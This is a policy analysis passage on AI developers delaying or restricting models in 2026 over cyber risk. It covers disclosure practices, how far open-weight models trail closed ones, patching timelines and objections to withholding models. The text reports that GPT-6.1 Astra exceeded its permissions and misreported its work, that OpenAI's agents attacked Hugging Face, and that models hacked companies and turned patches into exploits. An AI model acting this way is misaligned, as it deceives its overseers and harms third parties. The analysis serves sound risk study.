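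Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against a coordinated slowdown, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a few days earlier. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) summarizes his view that companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make their systems safe. He argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a developer whose model causes harm faces significant liability. On this view, each company can set its own pace, as Meta had done without asking others to go first.

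This argument works much better for GPT-6.1 Astra's problem, misreporting its work, than for GPT-6 Astra's, skill at breaking into computers. Customers have good reason to abandon an agent that misreports its work, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. But customers don't see skill at breaking into computers as a defect, and security teams pay for it. The victims of an attack may never have bought the product. Liability could make up for this, but a victim would have to trace the attack to a particular model and show that the developer was responsible.

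Google restricted Argon without any industry-wide agreement, as Zuckerberg could point out. But a 13-day delay does a company little harm, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required a six-month delay.

### Anthropic's delay without a failed test

Amodei announced a six-week training delay at Anthropic on November 30 and said that no security incident had caused it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

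Anthropic had not yet trained the model, so the delay depended on the company's readiness rather than on test results from the model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* lists advanced models' ability to find and exploit software flaws among the company's main worries.

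Anthropic's pause in general releases was closer to Google's restriction of Argon, because it was to last until Anthropic could better detect and prevent misuse. Business Today reports that the pause covered "some" models, and Scripps News reports that it covered new advanced models in general, but neither names them.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, and wants regulators to be able to stop the training or release of a model that fails safety requirements. Unlike Zuckerberg, he does not think voluntary action is enough. But he called stopping development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

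### How much the companies disclosed

| | Reason given | Public evidence | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its permissions and misreporting its work | Jain's remarks and press reports, without scores | The public release | No later release announced |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Misuse by hackers | A safety report of 217 pages | General access | 13 days |
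| Muse | "Safety and security" | None | The launch | "Several months" |
| Anthropic's next model | Unfinished security and alignment work | A description of the work | The start of training | At least six weeks |

Google disclosed by far the most, though outsiders had only its announcement when the restriction began. Its later report is less informative than its length suggests. Thezvi often could not tell what the scores meant, and found the description of the safeguards vague because Google was protecting trade secrets. Google has been less forthcoming about accidents. According to KTVU, it disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

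OpenAI published far more about GPT-6 Astra than about GPT-6.1 Astra because developers normally publish a system card when they release a model. A cancelled release also does not trigger the disclosure duty in California's SB 53. As a result, the public may learn least about the models that a developer considers too unsafe to sell. OpenAI could name the two evaluations and publish the scores without helping an attacker. Other developers could then check whether their own agents get worse in the same way when trained to be more persistent.

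## Whether holding a model back reduces cyber risk

Most of the developers that held back a model in 2026 because of its cyber skills wanted to give defenders time. This works only if attackers lack an equally good tool while the restriction lasts, defenders use the time to find flaws and write fixes, and those fixes reach people's computers before an equally good tool spreads. If any of these conditions is not met, the delay may achieve very little.

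A delay can also give the developer time to finish its safeguards, as it did for Anthropic between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But safeguards on one company's model don't fix the software flaws, which other models will eventually find.

### How far other models trail

An attacker who cannot get a restricted model can try to get past the safeguards on a rival's closed model, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the restricted model therefore roughly limits how long a delay can keep its capabilities from attackers.

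In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

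*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) gives a newer estimate. It uses Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and covers GLM-5.3, the August successor to GLM-5.2.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
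| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None, as it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

AISI considers the short tasks better evidence than the simulated networks because it has only a few of those networks. A model with the necessary hacking skill may also get stuck in a network because it cannot manage a long job. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it probably slightly underestimated what they can do.

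The gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But in July 2026 the open models only matched closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

An early test suggested that this would take some time. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that same month, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot released the model's weights. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of known flaws in Chrome's V8 component, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not run an attacker's code in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards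 off, did so in 20 on average. The agencies based their overall estimate of Kimi K3 on this one benchmark, so they were less certain than usual.

The Decoder suggests that distillation from other companies' models may help explain Kimi K3's weakness. If rivals depend on distillation for cyber skills, withholding a model also deprives them of training material. They could then take longer to match a withheld model than one that anyone can use.

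Open models do much better on some other cyber tasks. In November, the security company A Security tested seven models on web applications that contained planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any closed model in the test, and cost $0.81 per finding, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test included none of Anthropic's models, and the cost figures left out much of a full scan. Still, for ordinary web flaws, withholding a frontier model may give defenders no extra time. The closed models' lead seems to matter most for building difficult exploits and attacking well-defended systems.

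The lead could also shrink quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind in general ability. Cyber skills may take longer to match, as Barry's figure suggests, but a developer should not count on having six months.

### Finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes

Defenders can make good use of early access. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla thinks this could end the attackers' traditional advantage. A skilled attacker could once spend months looking for a single flaw that defenders had missed, but if a model finds such flaws easily, defenders can fix them first.

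Mozilla is an unusually favourable case, because it has a security team and controls the software it needs to fix. Most organizations have to install fixes that somebody else wrote, and many do this slowly. The US government keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, as quoted by the security company Eclypsium. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

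Organizations partly fixed another 58% of these flaws and left 16% unfixed, though they had especially good reason to fix them all (Blizine, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that organizations had 50% more of these flaws to fix than in the previous year and that, according to Verizon, they often had too little time to patch them all. A programme that finds thousands more flaws will lengthen this backlog before it improves security. CPO Magazine points out that Verizon's data end in October 2025, so they do not show how organizations coped with the models of 2026.

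Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack was 63 days in 2018 and is now negative, meaning that attacks start before a fix is available. This average covers only flaws that attackers exploit. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. Defenders therefore need to find zero-days before attackers do, in addition to patching faster.

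A security fix can help attackers because it shows them which code was flawed. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes without access to the source code. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company turned off their safeguards.

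Open models can now do the same. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the later changes that Mozilla had made to the browser's public code but not yet sent to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to steal files. The Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, and that a similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000.

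The model also used an unpublished flaw to escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it. Either Mozilla's search in the spring with the much stronger Mythos Preview missed the flaw, or the flaw entered the code later. In both cases, a single large search does not make a browser permanently safe, and defenders need continuing access to strong models.

### What five months would be worth

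How much withholding a model reduces cyber risk depends heavily on how quickly organizations install patches. Suppose, for illustration, that a withheld model reveals 1,000 flaws on its first day, fixes for all of them are ready immediately, and rivals match the model after five months (150 days). A flaw counts as closed at a typical organization once it has fully installed the fix.

Verizon's data suggest two possible rates. At the fast rate, the organization closes half of its remaining flaws every 43 days. At the slow rate, it closes 26% of them in a year. The share of flaws closed after *t* days is then:

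- fast: 1 − 0.5^(*t*/43)
- slow: 1 − 0.74^(*t*/365)

If defenders get access two months late, they have only 90 days before rivals catch up:

| Patching rate | Flaws closed with immediate access | Flaws closed with access two months late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 911 of 1,000 | 766 of 1,000 |
| Slow | 116 of 1,000 | 72 of 1,000 |

The fast rate is optimistic because Verizon's median apparently covers only flaws that organizations fully fixed, while the slow rate is pessimistic because it ignores partial fixes. Both rates leave out the time it takes to find flaws and write fixes. If that took a month, the fast organization would close 855 flaws instead of 911.

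Late access does the most harm to an organization that patches quickly. The number of flaws it still has open when rivals catch up rises from 89 to 234. The two months make little difference to the slow organization, which would have nearly 900 flaws open anyway. At its patching rate, half would still be open after more than two years. No developer is likely to keep a lead that long, so a slow organization would gain far more from automatic updates than from a longer delay.

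A developer should therefore give defenders access as soon as it decides to withhold a model, or earlier. If it spends the first two months deciding whom to trust, it uses up 40% of the available time.

### What happened after GLM-5.3

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was by then just as capable, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little visible harm. The "Black October" wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed soon afterward, along with more reports of hacking. Lambert largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

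His comparison leaves out what defenders did in the meantime. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for around five months. Supporters of the delay would also have expected an equally capable model to do less damage in September than in April.

GLM-5.3 may not have equaled Mythos Preview, either. If Barry counted the lag from GLM-5.3's release in August, it matched the closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by Irregular, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leading models.

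Black October does not prove the opposite. Many disclosures come from defenders who want a flaw fixed, and a hack seldom reveals which model the attacker used, if any. As Lambert notes, someone using the Firefox attack would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

The delay probably helped the makers of widely used software, since they used the restricted model to find and fix real flaws. There is much less reason to think it protected organizations that had not installed the fixes.

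### Costs and objections

Restrictions can leave defenders without help when they are responding to an attack. While Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified its work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. It also describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have.

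Developers can answer that they should approve more defenders before an emergency. This would have helped Hugging Face, whose problem was a blocked function rather than a secret model. But a small hospital without security staff could do little with direct access, and would benefit more if its software suppliers had it. Open models are an imperfect substitute. In A Security's test, DeepSeek's model strayed from its assigned lead more often than the others, which could cause a defender to probe systems without permission.

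People also disagree about how much open models help stop cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. A critic from SaferAI called this overstated.

Early access also gives selected companies a commercial advantage, because they can secure their products and learn to use the model before their competitors do. Governments with early access might keep the flaws they find secret and use them for spying. A developer can limit partners to defensive work and require them to report flaws to the software's maintainers, but it would struggle to enforce such terms against a government. It can limit the commercial advantage more easily by setting a date when exclusive access ends. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer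 to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a broader bargain, in which developers that get permission to cooperate on security would regularly publish capable open-weight models after independent risk evaluations. This would spread the benefits more widely, but the releases would be irreversible.

Withholding a model also hinders independent researchers. AISI warns about open-weight models but acknowledges that some safety research, including some of its own, requires a model's weights. Outsiders also cannot check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use. A developer can invite outside testers, and AISI and Irregular have published results that complicated OpenAI's account of Astra. But invited testing is a weaker check than open access, because the developer chooses the testers and the conditions. A public body with a right to test withheld models would answer this objection better than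 invited testing does.

A spy agency that secretly copied the weights could use the model at once, while defenders still believed they had months to prepare. This risk is a reason to protect the weights and give defenders early access, but a poor reason to release the model. A developer also has to protect the weights of a model it offers to the public, and attackers would still want a stolen copy without safeguards.

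Withholding a model from the public does not remove the danger from internal use, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Releasing the model would not have prevented that attack, and would have added the risk of misuse by customers. But a developer cannot justify unrestricted internal use on the grounds that it has withheld the model from everyone else.

Some critics suspect that developers announce that a model is dangerous because it makes them look impressive. People said this about GPT-2, and Lambert thinks prominent commentators exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Publicity may well be part of the motive, but a developer that withholds a model also gives up sales. A developer can also have a selfish motive and still be right about the danger. Verified exploits and outside tests are better evidence of the danger than the developer's motive, so a developer that asks the public to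 trust its warning should publish as much of this evidence as it safely can.

Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that less cautious rivals will release similar models anyway. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had already closed much of the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but planned to delay releasing the weights by only two weeks. In that time, an organization would close about 20% of its flaws at the fast rate in the calculation above, and about 1% at the slow rate.

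*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precautions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber functions. Registration does less to reduce cyber risk once attackers can download an equally good model, and OpenAI's policy already allows the company to relax its safeguards in some such cases.

But Uren's conclusion was premature, since Kimi K3 still failed at the hardest exploits a month later. If a rival is four months behind, holding a model back gives defenders four months to work. They lose that time if the developer releases its model immediately because others will eventually catch up. It would make more sense to review the restriction whenever a rival publishes a stronger model, and to lift the parts that no longer keep anything from attackers.
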